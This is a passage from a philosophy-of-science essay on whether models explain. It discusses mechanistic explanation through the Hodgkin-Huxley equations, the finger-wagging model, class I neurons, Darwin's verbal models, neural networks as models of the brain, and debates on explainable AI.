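Craver's argument for insisting on mechanisms is that people who know the mechanism can control the target in more situations. As indirect evidence, he cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. The tube had a trap in its floor, and three of the seven animals learned to push from the end further from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, those three kept pushing from the far end. Craver concludes that they had learned a rule without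 grasping how the tube works. This is weak evidence, since pushing from the far end still got them the peanut and they had no reason to stop. Craver's argument doesn't depend on it, though, because the example of the opened window also supports his conclusion.

### The nerve impulse

The standard test case is a model that predicts extremely well. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is some 60 to 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. During an impulse, the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back below its resting level, and for a while afterwards the cell is harder to excite. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, wanted to account for this in numbers. They had worked with the giant nerve fibre of the squid, holding the voltage across its membrane at chosen levels and measuring the current.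 They wrote the total current as a sum of four parts:

I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³·h·(V − V_Na) + G_l·(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and a mixture of leaking ions. Each G is the maximum conductance for that kind of ion, a measure of how easily it crosses the membrane when its path is fully open. Each bracket is the difference between the membrane voltage and the voltage at which that ion has no net flow. The variables n, m and h (not the summary h used for the rooms) lie between 0 and 1 and set the fraction of the maximum conductance that is available. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, the fraction for sodium is 0.5³ × 0.6, or 7.5 per cent. Further equations describe how n, m and h change with voltage and time, and Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these equations to their measurements at fixed voltages.

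Hodgkin and Huxley then used their equations to calculate what happens when the membrane voltage is free to change. The equations gave the shape and height of the impulse, the threshold for starting one, the total movement of ions and the period of reduced excitability. The calculated speed of the impulse was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. This was a severe test because they had fitted the equations to a different kind of experiment.

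Yet Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to take the agreement as evidence that the equations were anything more than "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability". They thought equations of a very different form would probably have done as well. They did have a mechanism in mind. Three particles in the membrane must all be in place, each with probability m, and a fourth must not be blocking the way, which has probability h, so the combined probability is m³h. But they had used two variables for sodium because the curves were easier to fit with two than with one. They also wrote that their experiments were unlikely to reveal the molecular events behind the changes. Michael Mauk, whom Craver quotes, later remarked that they could have used lookup tables instead.

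Craver concludes that the equations don't explain the impulse and compares them to Ptolemy's circles. However, his quotation from the 1952 paper stops one sentence too early. In the next sentence, Hodgkin and Huxley say they do consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability "are a sufficient explanation of a wide range of phenomena".

The two statements are consistent because Hodgkin and Huxley could explain the impulse by the changes in permeability but couldn't explain those changes. The history *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* likewise credits them with explaining where the impulse comes from and adds that they made no commitment about the structures responsible. Kaplan and Craver's requirement gives the same result if one applies it to each variable separately. The voltage and the ionic currents are real features of the fibre, and the impulse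 fails if an experimenter removes the sodium from the surrounding fluid, but nobody in 1952 could say what n, m and h corresponded to. Craver comes close to this view when he grants that the equations explain a good deal once one adds what physiologists knew about membranes and ions. The comparison with Ptolemy therefore fits n, m and h but not the rest of the equation.

Physiologists took about two decades to accept the missing parts. Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through gated protein pores, which they called channels. Hille recalled that at the Biophysical Society's meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Researchers have since isolated the proteins, recorded from single channels, altered them genetically and blocked them with drugs. Craver uses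 this history to derive tests for whether a part is real. Researchers should be able to detect the part by several independent methods and use it to change something else, and the part should exist under the conditions in question and matter to the phenomenon.

The potassium channel turned out to have four similar voltage-sensing parts, which fits the n⁴ term in the 1952 equations rather well. Craver regards such matches as imperfect and fortuitous. But if explanation depends only on a model's correspondence to the mechanism, the equations explained slightly more than Hodgkin and Huxley could have known. This is merely odd on the ontic view, but on the epistemic view it is a reason to require evidence of the correspondence as well as the correspondence itself.

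### Two wagging fingers

The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model is a harder case for the requirement, because none of its variables corresponds to a part inside the body. It describes what happens when a person wags both index fingers in time with a metronome, either as mirror images (both inwards, then both outwards) or in parallel (both left, then both right). As the metronome speeds up, the parallel movement abruptly turns into the mirror movement, but the mirror movement never turns into the parallel one.

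In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and H. Bunz described this with one equation for the relative phase φ, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. The phase φ is 0 for the mirror movement and π for the parallel one.

dφ/dt = −a·sin φ − 2b·sin 2φ

The constants a and b are positive, and b becomes smaller relative to a as the fingers speed up. If φ is slightly away from 0, the deviation shrinks at the rate a + 4b, so the mirror movement always recovers. If φ is slightly away from π, the deviation shrinks at the rate 4b − a, so the parallel movement recovers only when b is greater than a/4. With a = 1, the rate is 1 at b = 0.5 and 0.2 at b = 0.3. At b = 0.2 it is −0.2, so the deviation grows and the fingers switch from the parallel movement to the mirror movement.

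The equation also implies that the parallel movement should take longer and longer to recover from a nudge as the speed rises toward the critical value. Its authors had not fitted the equation to produce this result. Kelso and his colleagues later nudged people's fingers and found the slower recovery.

This equation gives the next phase from the present one, unlike a fitted curve such as 12·0.8ᵗ, so an experimenter can push a finger and keep using the equation. If u is the whole state of a person's brain, nerves and muscles, and h(u) is the relative phase of their fingers, the equation comes close to satisfying the matching condition.

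Kaplan and Craver deny that the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger wagging explains anything, because relative phase and wagging speed both describe behaviour, and the parameters a and b don't represent any nerve or muscle. In Ross's account of the debate, Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero answer that a model explains if it describes what happens and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Stated that way, their criterion would also count a barometer reading as an explanation of a storm, since we can predict that a storm would have followed if the needle had dropped.

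The finger model differs from the barometer because speeding up the metronome makes the fingers switch, whereas jamming the needle doesn't affect the storm. Craver discusses a similar case, Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from water into glass. He accepts that the law shows how the angle depends on the materials and the direction of the beam, but denies that it shows why light bends at all. By the same reasoning, the finger model explains why somebody's fingers switched at a certain moment (the metronome had passed the critical speed), but not why people have a critical speed. Kaplan and Craver don't make this distinction when they deny that the model explains.

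Some dynamical explanations, which describe how a system changes over time, resemble mechanistic explanations. Zednik (2011) discusses two that use the same mathematics as the finger model: Thelen and colleagues' account of why infants keep reaching for a toy's old hiding place, and Beer's analysis of a simple simulated agent that sorts objects into categories. Zednik observes that philosophers often treat the finger model as the typical dynamical explanation. This has given equations of this type a misleading reputation.

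### Different neurons that fire alike

Ross argues that some models explain because they leave the mechanism out. In 1948 Hodgkin injected steady currents into single nerve cells from crabs. The neurons he called class I begin firing very slowly and speed up smoothly as the current increases. Class II neurons start at a higher rate, which then hardly changes. Physiologists have since found class I firing in many animals and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ enormously inside (there are more than a hundred molecularly distinct potassium channels, for example), so we need to explain why they all fire in the same way.

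Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the main part of an answer in 1986, with this equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)·r

Here the prime marks a rate of change. The variable θ is a position on a circle, and one full turn is one impulse. The input is r, measured so that the threshold is at zero. If r is negative, θ comes to rest, and if r is positive, θ keeps going round. Calculus shows that each turn then takes time π/√r, so the firing rate is √r/π. As in the class I pattern, the rate climbs smoothly from zero, doubling when r quadruples.

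Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a family of neuron models reduces to this equation. The models in the family, which include models of class I neurons, all go from rest to firing through the same kind of transition. For each model, a continuous transformation turns its solutions into solutions of the simple equation. The matching condition therefore holds here too, with the transformation as the summary.

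Ross says the equation fails Kaplan and Craver's requirement. The variable θ represents the cell's overall activity rather than any part of the cell, and r comes from outside. She agrees that the equation alone might merely describe class I firing, but she says the equation and the proof that all those different models reduce to it together explain the shared pattern. She borrows the idea from the philosopher Robert Batterman, who calls this a minimal model explanation.

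The two rooms show why this is plausible. Imagine a hundred pairs of rooms that all lose a fifth of their total heat per step, although some pairs are joined by an open door and others separated by a thick wall. With the wall, the equations might be x′ = 0.7x + 0.1y and y′ = 0.1x + 0.7y. A detailed model of one pair explains how that pair cools, but to see that the door makes no difference to the total, one has to add the equations and notice that the exchanged heat cancels. More detail about doors would not improve the explanation, contrary to what Kaplan says about detail in general. He could reply that he meant relevant detail, but somebody first has to show that the door is irrelevant by adding the equations.

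Kaplan and Craver anticipated something like Ross's case. They wrote that finding a similar pattern in other systems does nothing to explain the original phenomenon and only means that more phenomena need explaining. Ross answers that the shared pattern is the phenomenon these neuroscientists want to explain. She is right about that, and a detailed account of a crab neuron wouldn't answer their question.

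Mechanists have a better reply. The theorem is about equations, and it applies to a rat's neuron only if some more detailed model of that neuron is roughly correct. Physiologists build such models from measurements of ion channels, so the minimal explanation depends on mechanistic work. A mechanist might also say that class I neurons do share an organisation, in which a fast process drives the voltage up and a slower one brings it down. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that describing a mechanism's organisation while leaving out its parts is still mechanistic explanation. But class II neurons have this organisation too, so it can't be what makes class I neurons alike.

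### Shared computations, and understanding without a mechanism

In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2013), Mazviita Chirimuuta raises a related objection about what neurons compute. In a calculation called normalisation, a neuron's output is its own input divided by the sum of a constant and the combined input to a group of neurons that includes it. If the neuron's input and the constant are both 10, and no other neuron in the group is active, the output is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. If the group's combined input rises to 40, the output drops to 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. Neuroscientists have found this pattern in the fruit fly's sense of smell and in the visual system of mammals, though the circuits that do the dividing appear to differ.

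Chirimuuta thinks that what normalisation achieves can explain why neurons do it. It keeps their responses within a limited range and reduces how much neighbouring neurons repeat each other. This reason would still hold if somebody discovered a new circuit for division. Kaplan holds that computational models explain only as far as they describe mechanisms. The two can coexist, because how a neuron divides and why dividing is useful are different questions. However, Chirimuuta's kind of explanation needs its own evidence. Showing that normalisation makes coding more efficient doesn't show that neurons normalise for that reason.

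In *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, Raoul Gervais (2015) defends dynamical models that describe no mechanism. He concedes that prediction, counterfactual claims and the ability to cover many cases don't make such models explanatory, but he argues that they can explain by giving understanding. His example is Voss's model of strong anticipation, in which one system runs ahead of another that drives it. The argument also suits the finger model, because its equation for φ can be pictured as a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys, a deep one at the mirror movement and a shallower one at the parallel movement. As the fingers speed up, the shallow valley flattens out and the ball rolls into the deep one. Anyone who pictures this can see why the switch goes only one way, without calculating anything.

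People who use the landscape can correctly answer new questions, such as what happens to recovery times near the switch. This shows that they understand how the fingers' timing behaves, though not the nerves and muscles that produce it. The feeling of understanding alone proves little, since the students in Craver's lecture about black holes in nerve cells had that feeling but could not have correctly answered new questions about nerves. A mechanist can accept all of this and still decline to call the landscape an explanation, but the disagreement is then mostly about the word "explanation".

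In *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, Johannes Findl and Javier Suárez (2021) examine an early pandemic model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. The model began as a curve fitted to the number of deaths and did not represent infections or contacts between people. Findl and Suárez say that it gave "descriptive understanding" of the epidemic's course, which governments could act on, but they don't say that it explained the epidemic.

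This is compatible with everything Kaplan and Craver require of explanations. But the model, like 12·0.8ᵗ, depended only on time. Policymakers mainly needed to know what would happen if they closed or reopened schools and workplaces, and the model could not represent those interventions. It also underestimated deaths. In early April 2020, the institute projected about 60,000 in the United States by August, and the country passed that figure before the end of April.

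### When no two targets are the same

Kaplan and Craver's requirement is written as if there were one mechanism to match, but no two monkeys have the same brain. The neurons in one animal's visual cortex don't all have exact counterparts in another's, so even a second monkey would fail as a model of the first if the variables had to match one by one. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) revise the requirement to allow for these differences. They were mainly interested in artificial networks as models of the visual system, but the revision is general.

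They first ask that the model run, which means taking new inputs of the kind the real system receives and producing the behaviour in question. They recommend the least detailed description that can still do this. A diagram with one box for each area of the visual cortex is too coarse, because nobody could feed it a photograph and get back the name of an object. Many box-and-arrow diagrams that are treated as mechanistic explanations in biology would also fail this test.

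Cao and Yamins also require researchers to connect the model to a brain by the same kind of transformation that connects one brain to another. For the higher visual areas, they provisionally choose linear maps, in which a weighted sum of the activities of neurons in one animal predicts the activity of a neuron in another. If two neurons in the first monkey have activities of 10 and 20, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the predicted activity of the neuron in the second monkey is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. The same weights must work for every image. The model only has to predict a monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's neurons do.

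This is looser than a part-by-part correspondence, since a real neuron may match a mixture of many units in the model rather than a single one, but it still rules out many models. For example, a network with only one enormous layer between its input and output can in principle imitate the behaviour of a network with many layers. It would pass the first test, but Cao and Yamins argue that it would fail the second, because its units can't be mapped onto a series of brain areas in the way that one animal's areas map onto another's. They suspect that their two conditions together are stricter than the original requirement.

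Their diagram of the whole scheme includes the matching condition again. They simplify the brain and the model to a shared level of description, and require the model's steps at that level to agree with the changes in the simplified brain. Mathematicians say that a diagram that meets this condition "commutes".

The choice of linear maps is the least secure part. Cao and Yamins admit that no experiment has yet collected enough data to establish which transformations connect one animal's visual areas to another's. They have some support for linear maps, since under such a map the same area in two animals is more alike than two different areas in one animal. But some areas contain large groups of neurons that respond to faces, and a linear map can change how common such neurons are. If the right maps turn out to be narrower, some models that now pass will fail. The finger model fails either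 way, because Cao and Yamins require functionally relevant components and it has none.

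## What words can do that a running model may not

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin explained a great deal almost entirely in prose. Either his prose was enough without a model, or some of it amounted to one.

### Darwin's wolves

Dimech (2017) argues in *Modelling with words* that Darwin did use models and that they consisted only of words. In one, Darwin asks readers to imagine wolves that catch some prey by craft, some by strength and some by speed. He then supposes that deer, the fastest prey, become more common, or other prey scarcer, in the season when wolves are hungriest. He concludes that the swiftest and slimmest wolves would have the best chance of surviving, as long as they stay strong enough to bring down other prey when they have to.

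The parts of this model are wolves that differ in speed and build, several kinds of prey, and a hungry season. Its rule is that faster wolves are more likely to survive that season and breed. Darwin completes the rule in a second version, in which a cub is born with a tendency to chase certain prey. Some of its young inherit the tendency, and "by the repetition of this process" a new variety might form. Someone who applies the whole rule to one generation after another can conclude that the wolves will become faster.

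Dimech distinguishes Darwin's wolves from the theory of natural selection. Biologists often summarise the theory in three principles: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Dimech doesn't count these principles as a model, because they don't describe anything that they apply to. Darwin presented the wolves as imaginary and left out almost everything about real wolves, so that they could stand for selection in general.

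Darwin's description of the wolves gives a direction of change but no rate. Animal breeders estimate the change in one generation by multiplying how far the parents exceed their own generation's average by the heritability, which is the fraction of that advantage that reappears in the offspring. If the wolves that breed run 2 km/h faster than the average wolf and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation will be 0.8 km/h faster. If the heritability is 0.05, it will be only 0.1 km/h faster, which fits Darwin's description equally well.

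Even the direction of change can depend on numbers. Suppose 60 per cent of slim wolves survive the deer season, but only 50 per cent of those survive the rest of the year, when they need strength. For stocky wolves, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. Over the whole year, 30 per cent of the slim wolves survive and 32 per cent of the stocky ones, so the pack gets stockier even though it lives mostly on deer at the worst time of year. Darwin's condition about strength excludes this case, but one needs the percentages to know whether a particular pack meets it.

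Darwin's example of imaginary flowers raises a related problem. Insects visit a flower for its nectar and carry its pollen to other plants, so the flowers with the most nectar leave the most seedlings. Insects whose mouthparts reach the nectar a little faster also leave more young. Darwin can say that both populations will change, but each population's changes alter the conditions for the other. Whether they eventually stop changing is the same type of question as whether the heater with a delay settles at its set temperature.

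The philosopher Michael Weisberg recognises only physical, mathematical and computational models, and thinks words merely describe them. He discusses an account by the psychologists Shepard and Metzler of how people rotate objects in their minds. If somebody filled in the details, he says, a series of inputs, operations and outputs would replace the words. Dimech replies that being able to turn a verbal account into a program doesn't show that the account was a program all along.

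Dimech also considers the objection that using words to create a model doesn't make the model verbal. He answers that the causes of natural selection aren't mathematical principles. A biologist can represent them in equations or in a story, so Darwin's stories aren't just equations put into words. If a critic suspects a hidden procedure that is computational but not mathematical, Dimech again asks for a reason to think it exists.

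He is right that Darwin's wolves don't fit into Weisberg's three categories, but it is less clear that the words are the model. The wolves do the same things in a German translation, though all the words are different, and swiftness is a property of the wolves rather than the sentences. It seems better to call the model an imagined population that Darwin describes in words and readers can run in their heads. Either way, some purely verbal accounts give the reader a model, though its rule predicts only "more" or "less", not an amount.

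Only some models can be run in the imagination like this. Dimech mentions Craig Reynolds's simulated birds, called boids, to show that rules model nothing until somebody applies them to something. The boids follow three rules: avoid collisions with nearby birds, match their velocity, and stay close to them. They are much harder to imagine than the wolves. As long as the deer stay common, each generation of wolves is a little faster than the last, but whenever a bird turns, it changes what its neighbours have to do next. Reynolds used a computer to find out what the flock would look like.

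### Models that predict the brain

A model can also give the right answers to people who cannot say how it reaches them. Neuroscientists have this problem when they use artificial networks as models of the brain. (Here the brain is the target and the network is the model.)

*Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) describes how the problem developed in research on the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. Researchers record from neurons there and use a program to work out the intended movement, and the result can steer a cursor or a robotic arm. An early program, the population vector algorithm of 1986, assumes that every neuron has a preferred direction and that its firing rate rises or falls from its resting level with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one.

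Suppose that four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and that each one's firing rate can change from its resting level by at most 10 impulses per second. During a movement to the right, angled 37 degrees upwards, the right neuron fires at 8 above its resting level, the up neuron at 6 above, the left neuron at 8 below and the down neuron at 6 below. The algorithm treats each change as a vote for the neuron's preferred direction, or for the opposite direction if the change is negative. The votes add up to 16 for right and 12 for up, which gives the original angle of 37 degrees.

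A user can predict a good deal about this program without doing sums. If the neurons that prefer up fire harder, the cursor goes higher. If the electrodes pick up too many neurons that prefer right, the cursor leans to the right. Adding a second neuron that prefers right to the example confirms this, because the votes become 24 and 12 and the angle drops to 27 degrees.

Neuroscientists now think that the cosine rule and the assumption of evenly spread preferences are false. Yet they used the program for nearly three decades, and it worked better than it should have, partly because a brain steering a cursor in real time compensates for the program's bias. Later programs also accounted for how a movement was likely to continue. On Chirimuuta's account, decoding programs have become harder to understand as the technology has advanced. Networks now predict the responses of visual and motor neurons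 far more accurately than the older hand-written models did, but they do less to help scientists understand those neurons.

Chirimuuta regards this as a trade-off, and doubts that representing nature as accurately as possible can serve prediction, explanation and understanding at once. Her examples show that these aims have conflicted in neuroscience, but not that they must. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions better than Ptolemy's circles did, and they are also easier to understand.

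In research on vision, neuroscientists show the same photographs to an animal and to a network that has learned to name objects. They fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to predict the response of each neuron they record in the animal, then test the prediction on photographs not used in the fit. Thompson notes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that many such studies have found a correspondence between networks and the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Cao and Yamins think such a network can explain vision because it takes any photograph, performs the task, and has intermediate stages that line up with the brain's.

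Critics say that explaining the brain with a trained network replaces one black box with another. Thompson illustrates the complaint with an example from hearing. A neuroscientist wants to know whether a brain area represents the timing of a sound and its mix of frequencies separately or together. She builds a model for each possibility and tests which better predicts the recordings. Then a colleague trains a network to classify everyday sounds, and its activations predict the recordings better than either of her models. But nobody knows what the network's features are, because nobody designed them, so her question has no answer yet.

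Thompson thinks the critics should explain why accurate prediction is not a sign of success for networks, when they accepted it as one for models that people designed by hand. The hearing example suggests an answer. Each hand-built model embodies one hypothesis about the brain, so its success is evidence for that hypothesis. The network's success is evidence for a different hypothesis, that learning to classify sounds leads to features like the brain's. This hypothesis is interesting, but it concerns where the features come from and doesn't specify what they are.

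She also argues that whether something is a black box depends on what one wants to know, since anyone can look up all of a network's weights and activations. In 2021, she expected better tools to make networks easier to understand. She also warns against preferring a theory because it is easy to follow, as the truth about the brain may be complicated. That warning is sensible, but it doesn't make the networks more useful to a researcher who wants to know what a neuron responds to. The researcher can run the network on a photograph of a teapot and get an accurate prediction for that photograph, but still can't say which other photographs would excite the neuron.

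### Saying roughly what would happen

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences, in rough outline, without exact calculations. The idea comes from the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and Richard Feynman held a similar view. An oracle that always predicted correctly would not count as a theory by this standard, because nobody could see how it got its answers.

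Somebody who thinks of the air in a sealed tin as a crowd of tiny particles can see that heating it makes them move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure. Working out how much it rises takes a calculation. If the temperature goes from 20 to 100 degrees Celsius (293 to 373 degrees above absolute zero), the pressure is multiplied by 373/293, a rise of about 27 per cent.

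The population vector algorithm passes the test easily, while the networks that replaced it mostly fail. The heater with a delay is in between. Someone who has studied the table of temperatures can say that a strong correction combined with a delay produces swings, but hardly anyone would have said so on first reading the description. A person has to run the model first.

De Regt and Dieks say that whether a theory passes their test of intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and background, so they don't claim that the same theories are intelligible to everybody. In the seventeenth century, people generally thought that bodies could intelligibly affect one another only by contact. After Newton's theory of gravity succeeded, physicists treated attraction across empty space as a model of intelligibility. But this history mixes being able to use a theory with being comfortable with it.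 Christiaan Huygens, for example, could follow Newton's reasoning about gravity although he rejected attraction at a distance. The test is more useful if it measures only the ability to use a theory.

De Regt argues in *Scientific understanding* that scientists often gain understanding from theories and models that are highly unrealistic, or even fictional. The population vector algorithm shows how this can happen and why it is risky. Its users understood the algorithm very well, but they understood the motor cortex only as far as it resembled the algorithm, and they couldn't learn how close the resemblance was just by reasoning about the algorithm. De Regt therefore also requires a theory to be consistent and to fit the observations.

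The test does not require language. The particles in the tin are easier to picture than to describe, and de Regt thinks that being able to visualise a theory often makes it more intelligible. The landscape with two valleys helps people predict when wagging fingers will switch, and they could give their prediction by pointing.

Knowing the right words isn't enough either. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is explainable AI), repeats de Regt's example of a student who correctly says that global warming happens because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is increasing, but who may know nothing about the greenhouse effect. He might think that the planet would cool down again if carbon dioxide stopped increasing, because the cause he learned was the increase. He could work out that the planet would stay warm if he knew that the gas absorbs heat radiating from the ground and sends some of it back.

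Páez describes a 2021 experiment that found a similar gap, in which van der Waa and colleagues gave people advice from a computer system. Some also saw the rule behind the advice, and others saw an example of how a different situation would have changed it. Those who saw rules got better at identifying the factor that had decided a case, but no better at predicting the system's advice in new situations. The examples improved neither ability. The experiment shows that people can learn to identify what caused a decision without learning to predict the next one. It can't show that rules never help people predict, and other rules might have done better.

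### Seeing why without being able to say it

The philosopher Peter Lipton described the opposite case in "Understanding Without Explanation", published posthumously in de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009). His example is retrograde motion. Planets such as Mars usually drift one way against the stars, but sometimes they stop and move backwards for a few weeks. Someone who has never understood this turns the handle of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system with balls for the planets. She looks from the ball for the earth, past the ball for Mars, to the wall behind. The spot on the wall where Mars appears moves steadily one way but doubles back whenever the earth passes Mars on the inside.

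The earth moves at about 30 kilometres per second and Mars at about 24. When the earth overtakes Mars, at a distance of about 78 million kilometres, Mars falls behind by nearly 6 kilometres every second, so it appears to move backwards by about a third of a degree a day. When the two planets are on opposite sides of the sun, their speeds add up, and Mars appears to move forwards by about 0.7 degrees a day.

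Lipton says the person with the orrery has learned what causes retrograde motion, and therefore understands it, even if she couldn't put it into words. He makes the same claim about a scientist who becomes expert at running a complicated machine. But he thinks an explanation has to be explicit, so he doesn't count this unspoken understanding as one.

Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, accepts that these are real cases of understanding but argues that an explanation would always provide more. He compares two people who know that flipping a switch makes a device oscillate. Dan can make it oscillate but can't put what he knows into words, while Emily can do both. She knows everything Dan knows and also knows that the English sentence refers to this fact, which Khalifa counts as additional understanding of the device.

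This is not convincing. Emily's extra knowledge is about English. If she also learned to say the sentence in Finnish, she would know more about what sentences refer to, but surely nothing more about why the device oscillates. Khalifa has a better argument, which is that explaining may not need speech. If a man who can't speak explains the switch in sign language, nobody doubts that he has explained it. Dan could do much the same by flipping the switch in front of an audience to show them what causes what. But then Dan has an explanation, so he is no longer an example of understanding without one.

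Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Lipton's case refutes this only if grasping an explanation requires being able to state it. So Strevens and Lipton may disagree only about whether an explanation has to be a statement. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about whether a storm's causes are its explanation, or whether the explanation is a statement of those causes.

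Lipton's critics could make more of the fact that a false model can also give a feeling of insight. Someone could build an orrery for Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth fixed in the middle and Mars on a small circle that travels round a large one. A person who turned its handle would see Mars double back whenever it swung through the near side of the small circle. She would feel that she had seen why, and she could predict roughly when it would happen next, but she would be wrong about the cause. Lipton can answer that only the user of the sun-centred orrery has knowledge, since only that machine represents the causes correctly. But neither user can tell from the feeling of insight which machine she has. If one can say that the earth overtakes Mars, and the other that Mars travels on a small circle, somebody else can at least point out that the two claims conflict and look for evidence.

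### Reading aloud

Some critics of cognitive psychology deny that computational models explain anything about people, whether or not anyone understands the models. One of their examples is the network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to produce the past tense of English verbs. Like young children, it went through a stage of adding regular endings to irregular verbs before learning the correct forms. The critics say that the network reproduces what children do without explaining how they do it, and that finding out would require studying the developing brain.

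They make a similar complaint about Max Coltheart's computational model of reading. In their view, saying that readers have access to a "mental lexicon" only restates what needed explaining, which is that people recognise the words they know.

Part of this criticism is that a model must map onto a mechanism. That requirement may well rule out a particular model, but it can't show that no computational model explains, since researchers might find the parts later, as they did with ion channels. The charge of redescription is also too hasty. Coltheart's model has two routes from print to speech. One looks up whole words, and the other converts letters into sounds by rule. If only the first were damaged, a reader would pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint" but could still read an invented word such as "slint". If only the second were damaged, the reader would pronounce "pint" correctly but fail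 on "slint". Neurologists and psychologists have described patients of both kinds. They knew about such patients before Coltheart's team wrote its program, so the model didn't predict them, but it does distinguish the two kinds, which the statement "people recognise the words they know" doesn't do.

Critics of the view that only a model can explain a system have a stronger argument about reasons. A woman asked why she pronounces "colonel" with an r may say that a teacher once corrected her and that this is the right way to say it. A program can produce the same sound, and so conform to the rule, without treating anything as right or wrong. Her answer is a verbal explanation that a simulation of reading wouldn't replace. It explains what she was trying to do, but not how she turns seven printed letters into a spoken word in about half a second.

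### Whether every network is explainable

In 2021, Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. They draw on several theories of explanation, including Hempel's, in which an explanation is a deduction from laws and conditions. If we replace one of the laws with a hundred smaller ones that together imply it, the conclusion still follows. The new deduction may be harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. To explain why a network put a photograph in a certain class, one would list the numbers that encode the photograph, all the network's weights, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class.

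Páez argues that the claim that every network has an explanation is either trivial or false. It is trivial if the explanation is whatever causes the output, known or unknown, because even a gust of wind has an explanation in that sense. He thinks it is false if it means that somebody can always write down a true account of how the output came about.

Páez is right that the first version is trivial. This is a problem for the ontic view, which holds that the causes themselves are the explanation, because its supporters can call a network explainable without having learned anything about it. His case against the second version is weaker. He says nobody can check the weights because nobody has direct access to the hidden layers (those between input and output). That may be true of a customer who uses a company's network over the internet, but the company can read every weight. He adds in support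 that many different sets of weights would fit the training examples about equally well. This is true, but it only means that the weights can't be worked out from the examples, and people who have the network can read them directly.

He also objects that Hempel's laws have to be general, while a list of weights is a list of particular facts. He is right about the argument as Erasmus and colleagues set it out, but the argument is easy to repair. The weights can be among the conditions, and the law can be the general rule for what a neuron does with its inputs. The neuron's output then follows from the conditions and the law. A strict follower of Hempel might still object that a rule chosen by engineers isn't a law of nature.

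Páez also rejects mechanistic explanations of networks, because he regards a network as a mathematical structure in which nothing causes anything. He grants that the computer running it is physical, but argues that each run may use different parts of the hardware. But a nerve cell also uses different ions for each impulse, and the impulse is still physical. If an engineer changes one activation while the network is running, the later activations change too. People normally accept this sort of evidence for a cause.

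A true account of a network's output is therefore possible, at least for people who have the weights. Páez's better point is that such an account would help almost nobody. He recommends asking what people can do with an account, such as predict the network's behaviour, repair the network or get a different result from it. Researchers can test these abilities, as van der Waa and colleagues did, without first agreeing on a definition of "explanation".

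Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that words will never fully state the rules behind a network's answers, because people can't fully state the rules by which they apply ordinary words either. He borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit and can't tell whether it means the rabbit, its ears or something else. A network's training pictures can be ambiguous in the same way. If every wolf in them stands in snow, the network may learn to label snowy scenes as wolves.

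The wolf example supports verbal explanation more than Demichelis allows. "It is responding to the snow" leaves out all of the network's weights, and it may well be wrong about some pictures. But it applies to a vast number of photographs that nobody has put through the network, and a researcher can use it to choose which ones to test first, such as a husky in snow or a wolf on grass. Running the network gives an answer for one photograph at a time, and somebody has to think of the snow to know that those two are worth testing.

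## How long a complete explanation has to be

The sentence about the snow is short because it leaves out nearly everything in the network. The mathematician John von Neumann suspected that a complete description might be no simpler than the network itself. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he discussed how people see that two shapes are alike. One can describe in words how to recognise a triangle, but then one has to add curved triangles, half-drawn triangles and so on, and triangles are a tiny part of what people recognise. Von Neumann thought that the wiring of the visual brain might be the simplest description of what it does, and that a verbal description might be longer and harder to handle.

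In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later used a similar argument against explaining opaque systems after they are built. She pointed out that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the system, so nobody would need the original. Any less faithful explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the system nine times out of ten, a doctor who relies on it can't tell which cases it gets wrong. Rudin recommends building systems that people can understand from the start.

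Her argument shows that a faithful explanation could replace the system, but it doesn't follow that the explanation would be as long as the system. Two programs can give identical outputs even if one is a thousand times longer than the other.

### Counting descriptions

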